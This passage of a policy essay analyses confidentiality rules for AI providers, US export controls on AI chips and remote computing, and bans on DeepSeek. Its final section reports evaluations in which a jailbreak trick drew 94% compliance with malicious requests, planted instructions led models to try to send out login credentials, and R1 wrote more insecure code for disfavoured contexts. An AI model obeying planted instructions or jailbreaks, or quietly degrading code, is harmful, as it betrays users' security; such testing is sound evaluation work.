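A doctor can apply this test without understanding the technology, by checking whether the AI company has signed the contract. OpenAI, for example, signs such contracts for some of its business services but not for ordinary ChatGPT accounts. A signature is only indirect evidence of careful handling, however, and the contract may allow more than patients expect. If it lets the company remove identifying details, the company can usually use the remaining data for its own purposes, including training.

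The rule also depends heavily on who asks. If a doctor asks a hospital's AI service the question about lithium and pregnancy, the contract protects it. If the patient types the same words into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA generally doesn't apply, because she isn't a healthcare provider and the company isn't working for one.

The tests give different answers for the same three ways of using AI:

| Test | Free account that trains on inputs | Closed model under a business contract that bars training | Open-weight model on the professional's own computer |
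|---|---|---|---|
| *Munir*, read literally | Allowed if the model is closed, although the tribunal names ChatGPT as unsafe | Allowed | Forbidden if the licence is open-source |
| *Munir*, read as "public" | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Informed consent needed | Allowed if the terms are good enough | Allowed if colleagues' access is under control |
| HIPAA | Forbidden for identifiable records | Allowed only with a business associate agreement | Allowed without a vendor contract |

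### When the terms change or nobody reads them

Tests based on a provider's terms fit professional confidentiality much better than tests based on a licence, but they are harder to apply. A solicitor may upload a letter on Monday with training switched off, then upload the same letter to the same model on Thursday and find training on again because she has opened a new account. Osborne Clarke thinks courts might ignore users' settings for the sake of a clear rule, which would be harsh on solicitors who had carefully switched training off. Lawyers can protect themselves by saving a copy of the terms and settings when they upload a document, since they may have to prove years later what the provider was allowed to do.

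Courts can also change an information flow after a user has shared the information, by ordering the company to keep it or hand it over. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times* case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted themselves. The requirement to keep new conversations ended that September. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero-retention agreements, so those contracts did protect customers from it. In January 2026 another judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. In *Heppner*, Rakoff quoted that decision to support the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they "voluntarily disclosed" to the company.

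People may not understand what they are disclosing. Rakoff thought that Anthropic's policy clearly put users on notice. Dominguez Braswell cited research that people tell chatbots sensitive things without appreciating what happens to the information, and noted that companies design chatbots to invite such trust. Each position seems right for different people. A solicitor can reasonably be expected to read the terms before she uploads a client's letter, because that is part of her job. It is much less reasonable to expect this of a frightened defendant, and Nissenbaum's objection to consent fully applies to him.

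Fields proposes checking whether the provider reserves the right in its terms to let a human see the data, for training, safety checks or sharing with others. If so, confidential documents should stay out of the service. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

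But Fields's test is probably too strict, because it would exclude any business service whose staff may look at a conversation to investigate misuse. Law firms have always let some outsiders see confidential papers, including translators, typists and computer repairers. The papers stayed confidential because these people had to keep them secret and could use them only for the job. The firm should ask the same of an AI provider's reviewers. Reviewers who must keep the letter secret and may read it only to investigate misuse are in much the same position as the translator, unless the company may also use the letter to improve its next product.

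## Export controls: from chips to rented computing power

While confidentiality rules protect people who send documents to an AI company, export controls are more about what the customer gets back. The US government wants to keep the computing power for advanced AI from certain foreign companies, especially Chinese ones. From 2022, its rules depended mainly on the chip and the place or company that received it. Since November 2026, they have also depended on who uses the chip remotely.

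### How export law classifies a product

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. It lists the controlled items and gives each type an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. A chip's classification depends on its technical specification, which is an artifact property. An exporter uses the classification and the destination to find out whether she needs a licence.

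Two other kinds of control concern the customer. An end-use control depends on how an item will be used. An exporter may need a licence for an ordinary pump if she knows that the buyer will use it to make nerve gas. An end-user control depends on who the buyer is. BIS's Entity List is a blacklist of organisations that can't receive US goods without a licence. Blacklisting can have effects well beyond exports. Malaysia has advised data centres not to host, lease space to or serve seven blacklisted companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

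The United States also claims legal authority over many goods made abroad with American technology. This matters because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips that the American company Nvidia designs.

### Total processing performance

BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do per second. The 2 accounts for the two operations in each step, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. Manufacturers usually count the two operations separately already, so multiplying the trillions of operations per second on a data sheet by the bit length gives the same result.

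Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the result is the same. If the results vary by bit length, the highest one counts.

TPP is a proxy for how useful a chip is for AI, but it measures only arithmetic performance. It leaves out how fast the chip reads from its memory and exchanges data with other chips, although both affect how well it trains and runs models.

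### Chips designed to fit the thresholds

BIS introduced its controls on AI chips in October 2022 because of national security concerns, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). At first, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure BIS later named TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

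Nvidia soon began selling a chip for China called the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was an H100 modified in the same way. The H800's TPP was more than three times the threshold, but Nvidia could still export it because it exchanged data too slowly to meet the second condition for restriction.

| Chip | TPP | Data exchange (gigabytes per second) | Covered in 2022? | Covered from late 2023? |
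|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia's A800 complied with the export limits but did little to serve their purpose, because it computed as fast as the A100 and was slower only at exchanging data with other chips. BIS found that Nvidia's versions for China offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by The Republic of Agora (2025). DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, another of these versions.

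*Where the Chips Fall*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that BIS relied too heavily on one specification, the speed at which chips exchange data, and didn't foresee how easily companies could get around it. Companies could understate the speed, or sell chips whose speed the buyer could change later. BIS also underestimated how much developers could do with large numbers of slower chips.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on data exchange. It kept the TPP threshold of 4,800 and added lower thresholds that also depend on "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This prevents a company from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each fall below 4,800. The new thresholds included a TPP of 2,400, and a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

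Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just below both thresholds. This time Nvidia gave up most of the arithmetic speed, but it gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100. A chip that runs a language model spends much of its time reading weights from memory, so the H20 is much better at running models than you would expect from its TPP. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell even this chip to China, then relented that summer.

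BIS went further in January 2026, when it agreed to consider licences for chips like the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic and has better memory. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), an independent laboratory must check every shipment's technical specification, and exports to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the company ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and applicants must list certain remote users by location and parent company.

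### Renting a chip that never moves

A developer in Shanghai that can't import H100s can rent some in another country. It sends its code and training data over the internet, trains the model on the rented chips, and downloads the finished weights. It gets the same model it would have trained on its own H100s, without importing any.

For years BIS agreed that this wasn't an export. In 2009 it advised that supplying computing power through the cloud is not subject to its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Similarly, it held that a company could let foreigners remotely use software on American servers as long as they didn't download it or receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

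Chinese companies used the gap. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, rented access to A100s through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, written before the new rule, called cloud access a "path of least resistance" for restricted companies. Chinese firms came to dominate the market for renting these chips in Southeast Asia, according to economist Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026).

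The older rules were therefore too narrow. They stopped a Chinese developer from training a model on H100s in Shanghai but not from training it on H100s in Malaysia.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let BIS regulate remote access directly. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says that a perceived gap in the agency's powers helped the bill pass. BIS issued its own rule in November under a 2018 law, without waiting for the Senate.

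### The November 2026 rule

The rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent the existing restrictions.

The central provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. It doesn't declare that renting out computing power is an export. Instead, it adds an end-use control to the chips, so the duty arises when somebody exports them or transfers them abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) set out the conditions. An exporter needs a licence if:

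- the items are advanced chips or computers under 3A090 or 4A090, or related items, software or technology (memory chips sold separately don't count)
- the exporter has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, directly or indirectly, to or for certain companies
- those companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

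In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking questions. BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States.

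Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of all the chips involved:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 are enough. Nvidia sells racks that hold 72.

At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s could repeat the main training run of Moonshot's Kimi K2 in just under four months, but a run of 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years. The threshold therefore lets a Chinese developer rent enough computing power in one data centre to train a model that was good by mid-2025 standards, but far too little for the largest runs. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the threshold.

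Suppose a data centre in Oslo orders chips from Nvidia and tells the company who will use them. These examples assume that it has no other Chinese customers:

| Customer and use | Chips | Does Nvidia need a licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| A Shanghai developer trains a language model | 1,000 H100s | Yes |
| The developer's subsidiary in Singapore does the same | 1,000 H100s | Yes, because its ultimate parent is in Shanghai |
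| A London developer does the same | 1,000 H100s | No |
| The Shanghai developer rents less | 500 H100s | No, because they total only 7.9 million TPP |
| The Shanghai developer rents slower chips | 6,000 H20s | No, because the H20 falls below the chip specification |
| A Shanghai online shop recommends products | 1,000 H100s | No, because of an exemption |

The trigger combines an artifact property (the chip's specification), an information flow (the computing service) and the identity of the company that receives it. The last row adds a fourth element, purpose. BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops and social media companies, because it doesn't think they pose the same security threat.

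A company that needs a licence may still get one, since BIS will consider each application individually.

The rule also contains a simpler control based on destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An exporter to these countries may need a licence even if the data centre has no Chinese customers.

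### Linked data centres, later changes and existing customers

A data centre could try to stay below 12,000,000 TPP by splitting one customer's chips between two buildings. The rule therefore counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose networks let them pool their computers, divide work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. They don't have to be near each other. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from those that serve everyone else.

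The rule also covers later customers. Suppose the Oslo data centre buys its H100s for a London developer, who leaves after a year. The data centre then offers the chips to the Shanghai developer. US export law treats a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a "transfer (in-country)", so the data centre's owner or operator needs a licence for the change, although the chips stay in the same racks. This applies even if the current owner took no part in the original export.

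A data centre also cannot avoid the control by buying servers from a foreign manufacturer. Export law normally exempts foreign products with small amounts of American content, but this control still applies to a covered American chip inside a foreign-made machine.

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". This is an unusual threat, because BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was lawful. Morrison Foerster thinks the agency's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements could be challenged. But data centres need new chips every few years, so they may not want to challenge the agency even if they could win in court.

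### Closed weights and published weights

A company that obtains a finished model's weights doesn't need the chips to train it. In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, BIS tried to control weights as well as chips. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, classified as ECCN 4E091. The threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute, the same proxy that California later used in SB 53.

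The control didn't apply to published weights. US export rules generally don't cover information that anyone can freely obtain, so a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil could have put the same file on a public website without one. If the aim was to keep powerful models from China, this looks backwards, since Chinese companies can also download a published model and nobody can recall it.

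BIS excluded open models because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. A developer that has spent billions on a closed model also has a strong commercial reason not to publish it. But the exclusion meant that a developer could take its model outside the control by choosing to publish it, even if the model was the most capable in the world.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including 4E091. American law therefore no longer has a special classification for finished model weights, though it restricts the computing power that a Chinese company can rent to train a model. Other export controls may still apply if somebody sends unpublished weights to a blacklisted company. The removal probably changes little in practice, because American developers don't want to give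 their best weights to competitors and thieves would have ignored the licence requirement.

### Training on a rival's outputs

Capability can also leave a country through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for chip restrictions. Reuters notes that distillation isn't illegal and is common elsewhere.

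Export law doesn't fit this flow well. A person who uses a chatbot receives text, not the software behind it, and BIS has traditionally not treated such access as an export. The November rule doesn't change that for outputs, but it restricts the computing power a rival needs to train on them. In April 2026 the White House's science office accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and said the government would share information with the developers.

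Most of the effort to prevent distillation has come from the companies themselves. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Chinese developers. Z.AI, a Beijing company, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date. One source blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the new limits on computing power could delay the model into 2027.

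A legal trigger for export controls on AI outputs would be hard to draft. An explanation of photosynthesis is harmless if a student in Shanghai reads it, and the wording is the same if a company adds it to a training set. Any harm depends on how many answers the recipient collects and what it does with them. An export rule would therefore have to be an end-use control, requiring AI companies to watch for customers who seem to be training a rival model.

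That would conflict with the confidentiality that other customers want. A provider that discards the law firm's prompts right after answering them can't check them later for suspicious patterns. If regulators required every provider to keep records for this purpose, the firm would lose its zero-retention contract, even though the records were meant to detect other customers' training runs.

### Early assessments

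BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the old ones, since Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain the same chips physically. It argues that large amounts of computing power could help them train models for weapons development, espionage and cyberattacks. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, likewise describes the rule as closing a loophole. This is the best argument for the rule, because if restricting the purchase of H100s is justified, it is hard to explain why renting them should be unrestricted.

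Early reports suggest that the rule matters because rented chips were important to Chinese developers. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the combined pressure from the chip rule and the American companies' defences in similarly dramatic terms. But these are forecasts made within weeks of the rule. Z.AI has released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size. If so, Chinese developers may respond to the rule partly by building models that need less computing power.

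The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports that data centre operators in Asia are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, fell by 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. This is consistent with Chinese customers leaving the market, although one month's price change could have other causes.

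Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk.

Garcia Herrero objects that the threshold is so low that it covers almost any AI data centre. It is low compared with the January 2025 rule. According to JD Supra, one part of that rule required a company to send BIS a certificate before its first shipment if the chips exceeded 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. But the new threshold applies to the computing power a data centre provides to companies from embargoed countries, not to its total size. A data centre with 50,000 chips and no such customers doesn't need a licence under section 744.24. Her criticism is stronger for Southeast Asia, where many data centres were counting on Chinese customers.

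Before the rule appeared, Nvidia reportedly told data centres to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The legal test is different. A data centre with 10,000 H100s that earned 20% of its revenue from Chinese developers would pass Nvidia's test, but it might be renting them 2,000 chips, well over the legal threshold. Nvidia has since warned customers that the rule could expose them to lawsuits if they serve Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

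Companies can send BIS comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to be among the main issues.

### Which cases the rule is likely to get wrong

**Split workloads.** A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres. No single data centre would exceed the threshold, but the developer would have 7,000 chips. The rule is under-inclusive here, but splitting is poorly suited to training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and this is much slower between distant buildings. If the developer connected the ten sites closely enough to overcome this, the sites might count as linked. Splitting works much better for running a finished model for customers, or for many small experiments, because each site can work alone.

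It also matters whether operators count each customer separately. If they must add up all the computing power they provide to companies from embargoed countries, 20 unrelated Chinese firms renting 40 H100s each would push a data centre over the threshold, even though none of them could train an advanced model.

The ultimate-parent test prevents a Chinese company from avoiding the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. It also covers Volvo Cars in Gothenburg, whose main owner is Geely of Hangzhou. If Volvo rented 1,000 H100s in Oslo to train driver-assistance software, the data centre's supplier would need a licence. But a start-up that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and has no Chinese parent may fall outside the rule, even if most of its engineers stay in Beijing.

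BIS has struggled with ownership-based rules before. In September 2025 it extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, but it then suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

An intermediary can make ownership harder to see. The Business Times cites a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. The rule's words "directly or indirectly" and "to or for" should cover such an arrangement. But the exporter still has to find out about it, and the contract it sees may mention only Speedmatrix.

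The rule would apply to harmless customers, such as a weather service or a Chinese hospital group that used 1,000 rented H100s to train a model to read X-rays. The exemption for recommender systems covers only one kind of harmless use. BIS could grant the others licences, but a hospital might find another supplier rather than wait for a US security review.

That exemption also has the opposite problem. An online shop could use its 1,000 H100s to recommend shoes by day and train a language model by night. The data centre can easily count the chips and look up where the customer is headquartered, but it may not be able to tell what the chips are calculating. To find out, it might have to inspect the customer's data, and many contracts forbid that for good reasons.

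**Chips in the United States.** Section 744.24 applies to exporting chips or transferring them abroad. If a Shanghai developer rents H100s in Virginia, the chips never leave the country, so this control doesn't seem to apply, even though the developer gets the same computing power as it would from chips in Oslo. American authorities can at least inspect a data centre in Virginia and order it to hand over its records, which is much harder in Norway. The House's remote-access bill would deal with this case more directly, because it applies when a foreign person uses a chip over the internet, whether or not the chip was exported.

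## Bans on DeepSeek: the app, the weights and the country of origin

Export controls limit what Chinese developers can get from abroad. Other rules limit which Chinese AI products people elsewhere can use, and most of the early ones concerned DeepSeek. The company is a hard case because its R1 model is available in several ways. Since early 2025, people have been able to use R1 through DeepSeek's own app, which sends what they type to China. They have also been able to rent it from cloud companies, such as Microsoft in the United States and Nebius in the Netherlands, or download the weights. A "DeepSeek ban" may therefore mean a ban on the app, the weights or everything the company makes.

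### Italy, South Korea and Berlin

Italy acted first. On 28 January 2025 its data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind DeepSeek how they handled personal data. They replied that they had never entered the Italian market, had removed the app from Italian app stores and weren't subject to the GDPR. But the Garante found that the website still worked and existing users could still log in.

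The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* ordered both DeepSeek companies to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy "in the context of the DeepSeek service". The Garante objected that the data was stored in China, that the privacy policy was only in English and didn't give a legal basis for each use of the data, and that DeepSeek had no representative in the EU.

The Garante's press release, *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks DeepSeek* (2025), sounds broader than the order. The order binds only the two companies behind DeepSeek, even though its definition of the service includes "software", which might seem to cover the weights. Those companies process no data when someone in Italy runs R1 on their own computer.

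South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads from app stores on 15 February 2025. The website stayed available, and Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* reports that people who already had the app could keep using it.

The commission published its findings in April. According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without users' consent and without mentioning it in its privacy policy. One of the Chinese companies, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance, also received the text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said it used this company's cloud services to improve security and the user experience. The commission considered the transfer of prompts unnecessary, and DeepSeek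 stopped it on 10 April.

The commission estimated that the transfers might have affected 1.5 million users. That figure looks like 50,000 daily users multiplied by the roughly 30 days of the service, which would count a person who opened the app every day about 30 times. The true number was probably much smaller.

The commission objected to how DeepSeek sent data abroad, not to China as such. One of its officials pointed out that ChatGPT also sends data abroad, but said that DeepSeek had "failed to inform users or obtain permission" (Korea JoongAng Daily, *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, 2025). Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and accepted some of the recommendations (Asia Business Daily, *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*).

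The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) objected to DeepSeek sending data to China. In May 2025 it asked DeepSeek to stop the transfers, meet the GDPR's conditions for them, or withdraw its apps from German stores. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June the regulator notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The regulator argued that Chinese authorities have extensive rights of access to data held by Chinese companies, and that users have no effective legal remedy in China.

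Apple and Google refused to block the DeepSeek app. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, announces a complaint against their refusal and mentions dispute settlement as a possible next step.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises two objections by Théodore Christakis. First, under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from people in the EU isn't making a "transfer", so Berlin seems to have cited the wrong breach. However, Berlin also accuses DeepSeek of passing the data on to Chinese processors, which could count as a transfer. Second, a notice of this kind isn't binding and leaves Apple and Google to judge a complicated privacy dispute. Christakis would prefer a binding order that companies can appeal against, as a last resort for firms that have no EU base and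 won't cooperate. The refusals suggest he is right about this.

None of the three regulators restricted the weights. South Korea's privacy chief called companies' use of open-source models "something to be encouraged", as long as agencies watch for security problems. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* reports the remark and gives DeepSeek's model as an example of an open-source model.

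### Government bans

The Star's *Berlin data protection authority joins moves against DeepSeek* (2025) reports that by mid-2025 NASA and the US Defense Department had forbidden employees to use the DeepSeek app, and Texas had banned it from state devices. Benzinga reports that Taiwan barred ministries from using DeepSeek's AI service and Australia banned DeepSeek from all government devices.

The US defence act for 2026 contains two bans with different scopes. It became law on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* requires the Defense Department to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems. This includes "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek", as well as AI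 from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%. Contractors can't use such AI to perform a defence contract. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers, for example for research, testing or critical functions.

The second ban covers the intelligence agencies' national security systems. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* defines its target as "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". An Army office that ran R1 on an offline computer would break the first ban unless it had a waiver. The CIA could probably do the same without breaking the second ban, because R1's weights aren't the DeepSeek application.

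Section 1532 applies based on a model's origin. Origin is an artifact property, because R1 remains a model that DeepSeek developed in China wherever it runs. But nobody can determine a model's origin by testing it, the way they can measure a chip's speed. The law firm Freshfields advises that contractors will have to investigate who developed their AI and who owns the developer.

It gets difficult to say whether AI was "developed by" DeepSeek once other companies modify the weights. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided. DeepSeek did almost all the work that went into the weights, but Perplexity developed the version that users get. Section 1532 doesn't define "successor", so a careful contractor would avoid both R1 and R1 1776.

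The mandatory part of the ban also doesn't cover all Chinese AI. It covers DeepSeek's R1 but not Kimi K2, which comes from Moonshot, another Chinese developer. For other developers based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, the Secretary only has to consider a ban, and contractors are covered only if he issues one.

### The No Adversarial AI Act

A bill from June 2025 would apply to all federal agencies and to developers from the same four countries. PYMNTS quoted its House sponsor, John Moolenaar, as promising a "permanent firewall" against hostile AI in government. Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) also describes the bill as a prohibition.

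The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would require a federal council to list AI that a foreign adversary "produced or developed". Agencies would then have to "review and consider for exclusion and removal" the listed AI. An agency that considered removing the software but kept it would seem to have complied. The head of an agency could also approve exceptions, for example for research or to protect critical functions, after notifying the White House budget office and Congress.

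The bill defines "foreign adversary entity" broadly, to include any company with its headquarters in one of the four countries, any company in which people or firms from there hold at least 20%, and anyone under their control. But the duty to consider removal applies to AI "provided by" such an entity. If an agency rented R1 from Microsoft, Microsoft would have provided a model that DeepSeek developed. The bill was presumably meant to cover this case, but a lawyer could argue that it doesn't.

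According to PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act*, the bill was still with the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform in June 2026. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The bulk-data rule

The US Justice Department took a different approach in a rule that came into force in April 2025. It restricts deals that give certain countries, or companies and people tied to them, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. The rule listed China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The thresholds depend on the type of data:

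- human genomic data on more than 100 people
- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers of more than 1,000 people
- precise locations of more than 1,000 devices
- health or financial data on more than 10,000 people.

The figures count the previous 12 months. Removing names doesn't help, because the rule also applies to anonymised and encrypted data.

Suppose an American hospital chain paid DeepSeek to summarise the records of 20,000 patients on its servers in China. The rule would allow this only if the chain met government security requirements meant to keep the Chinese company from seeing usable data. Since DeepSeek's servers need readable text to write a summary, the chain probably couldn't meet them. If the chain ran R1 on its own machines, the rule wouldn't apply, because no Chinese company would get access to the records.

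This rule also depends on a country, but the recipient's rather than the developer's. It would treat a Beijing company that hosted Meta's Llama the same way it treats DeepSeek. It can also apply to an American-made model. In one of the rule's examples, a Chinese company's American subsidiary trains a chatbot on Americans' health records and licenses it to its parent. The rule prohibits the licence if the subsidiary knew or should have known that the licence could give the parent access to the records.

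The rule regulates commercial deals, so it generally doesn't stop 20,000 patients from each typing their own symptoms into DeepSeek's app.

| Measure | Does it cover DeepSeek's own app? | R1 on an American company's cloud? | R1 on the user's own computer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order | Yes | No | No |
| South Korea's suspension | New downloads only | No | No |
| Berlin's notice | Yes, but without binding force | No | No |
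| Section 1532, for the Defense Department and its contractors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Section 6604, for intelligence agencies | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| No Adversarial AI Act, if passed | Agencies must consider removal | Unclear | Unclear |
| Bulk-data rule | Bulk sensitive data in commercial deals | No | No |

### Microsoft's two policies

In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the company didn't let its employees use the DeepSeek app. He worried that their data would go to China and that the app's answers might contain Chinese propaganda. Yet Microsoft had been offering DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud since January.

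There is no contradiction on data, because an employee who used the app would send Microsoft's documents to DeepSeek, while a customer who used R1 on Microsoft's cloud would send their own documents only to Microsoft.

The propaganda argument is harder to reconcile with the cloud service, because changing the host doesn't change the weights. Smith said that Microsoft had removed harmful side effects from the model, but he didn't explain how. In April the company had released its own retrained version, MAI-DS-R1, which it said answered 99.3% of test questions on topics that R1 tended to block. But Microsoft still offered the original R1, so customers who chose it got whatever bias DeepSeek had trained into it.

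### What local hosting doesn't remove

A rule based on country of origin makes most sense if the danger is in the weights. An office that runs R1 on a computer with no internet connection can keep its documents from reaching China, but the model will still give the answers DeepSeek trained it to give.

In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of altering or suppressing up to 85% of its answers to suit the Communist Party, Radio Free Asia reports. That figure can only plausibly refer to answers on politically sensitive topics. Promptfoo, a company that tests AI software, had found in January that DeepSeek's R1 model refused about 85% of 1,360 prompts on subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen.

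The committee blamed both automated filtering and built-in bias. People who run the weights on their own computers avoid a filter on DeepSeek's servers, but are still affected by bias in the weights.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's weights separately from its app by running them on machines it controlled. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones. When testers used a common trick to get round the models' safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Planted instructions also led DeepSeek's models to try to send out login credentials.

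That November, the security company CrowdStrike asked R1, again without DeepSeek's app, to write code, and added irrelevant details to some prompts. R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time without such details, and 27% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, sometimes after planning a full answer.

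This is good evidence that some of the problem remains when the model is hosted locally, but weaker evidence of sabotage. CrowdStrike suggested that the flaws could be an accidental result of training R1 to follow the party line. The 94% figure may just mean that DeepSeek spent less effort on safety training than its American rivals, which a company in any country could do. All these models date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for DeepSeek's later models.

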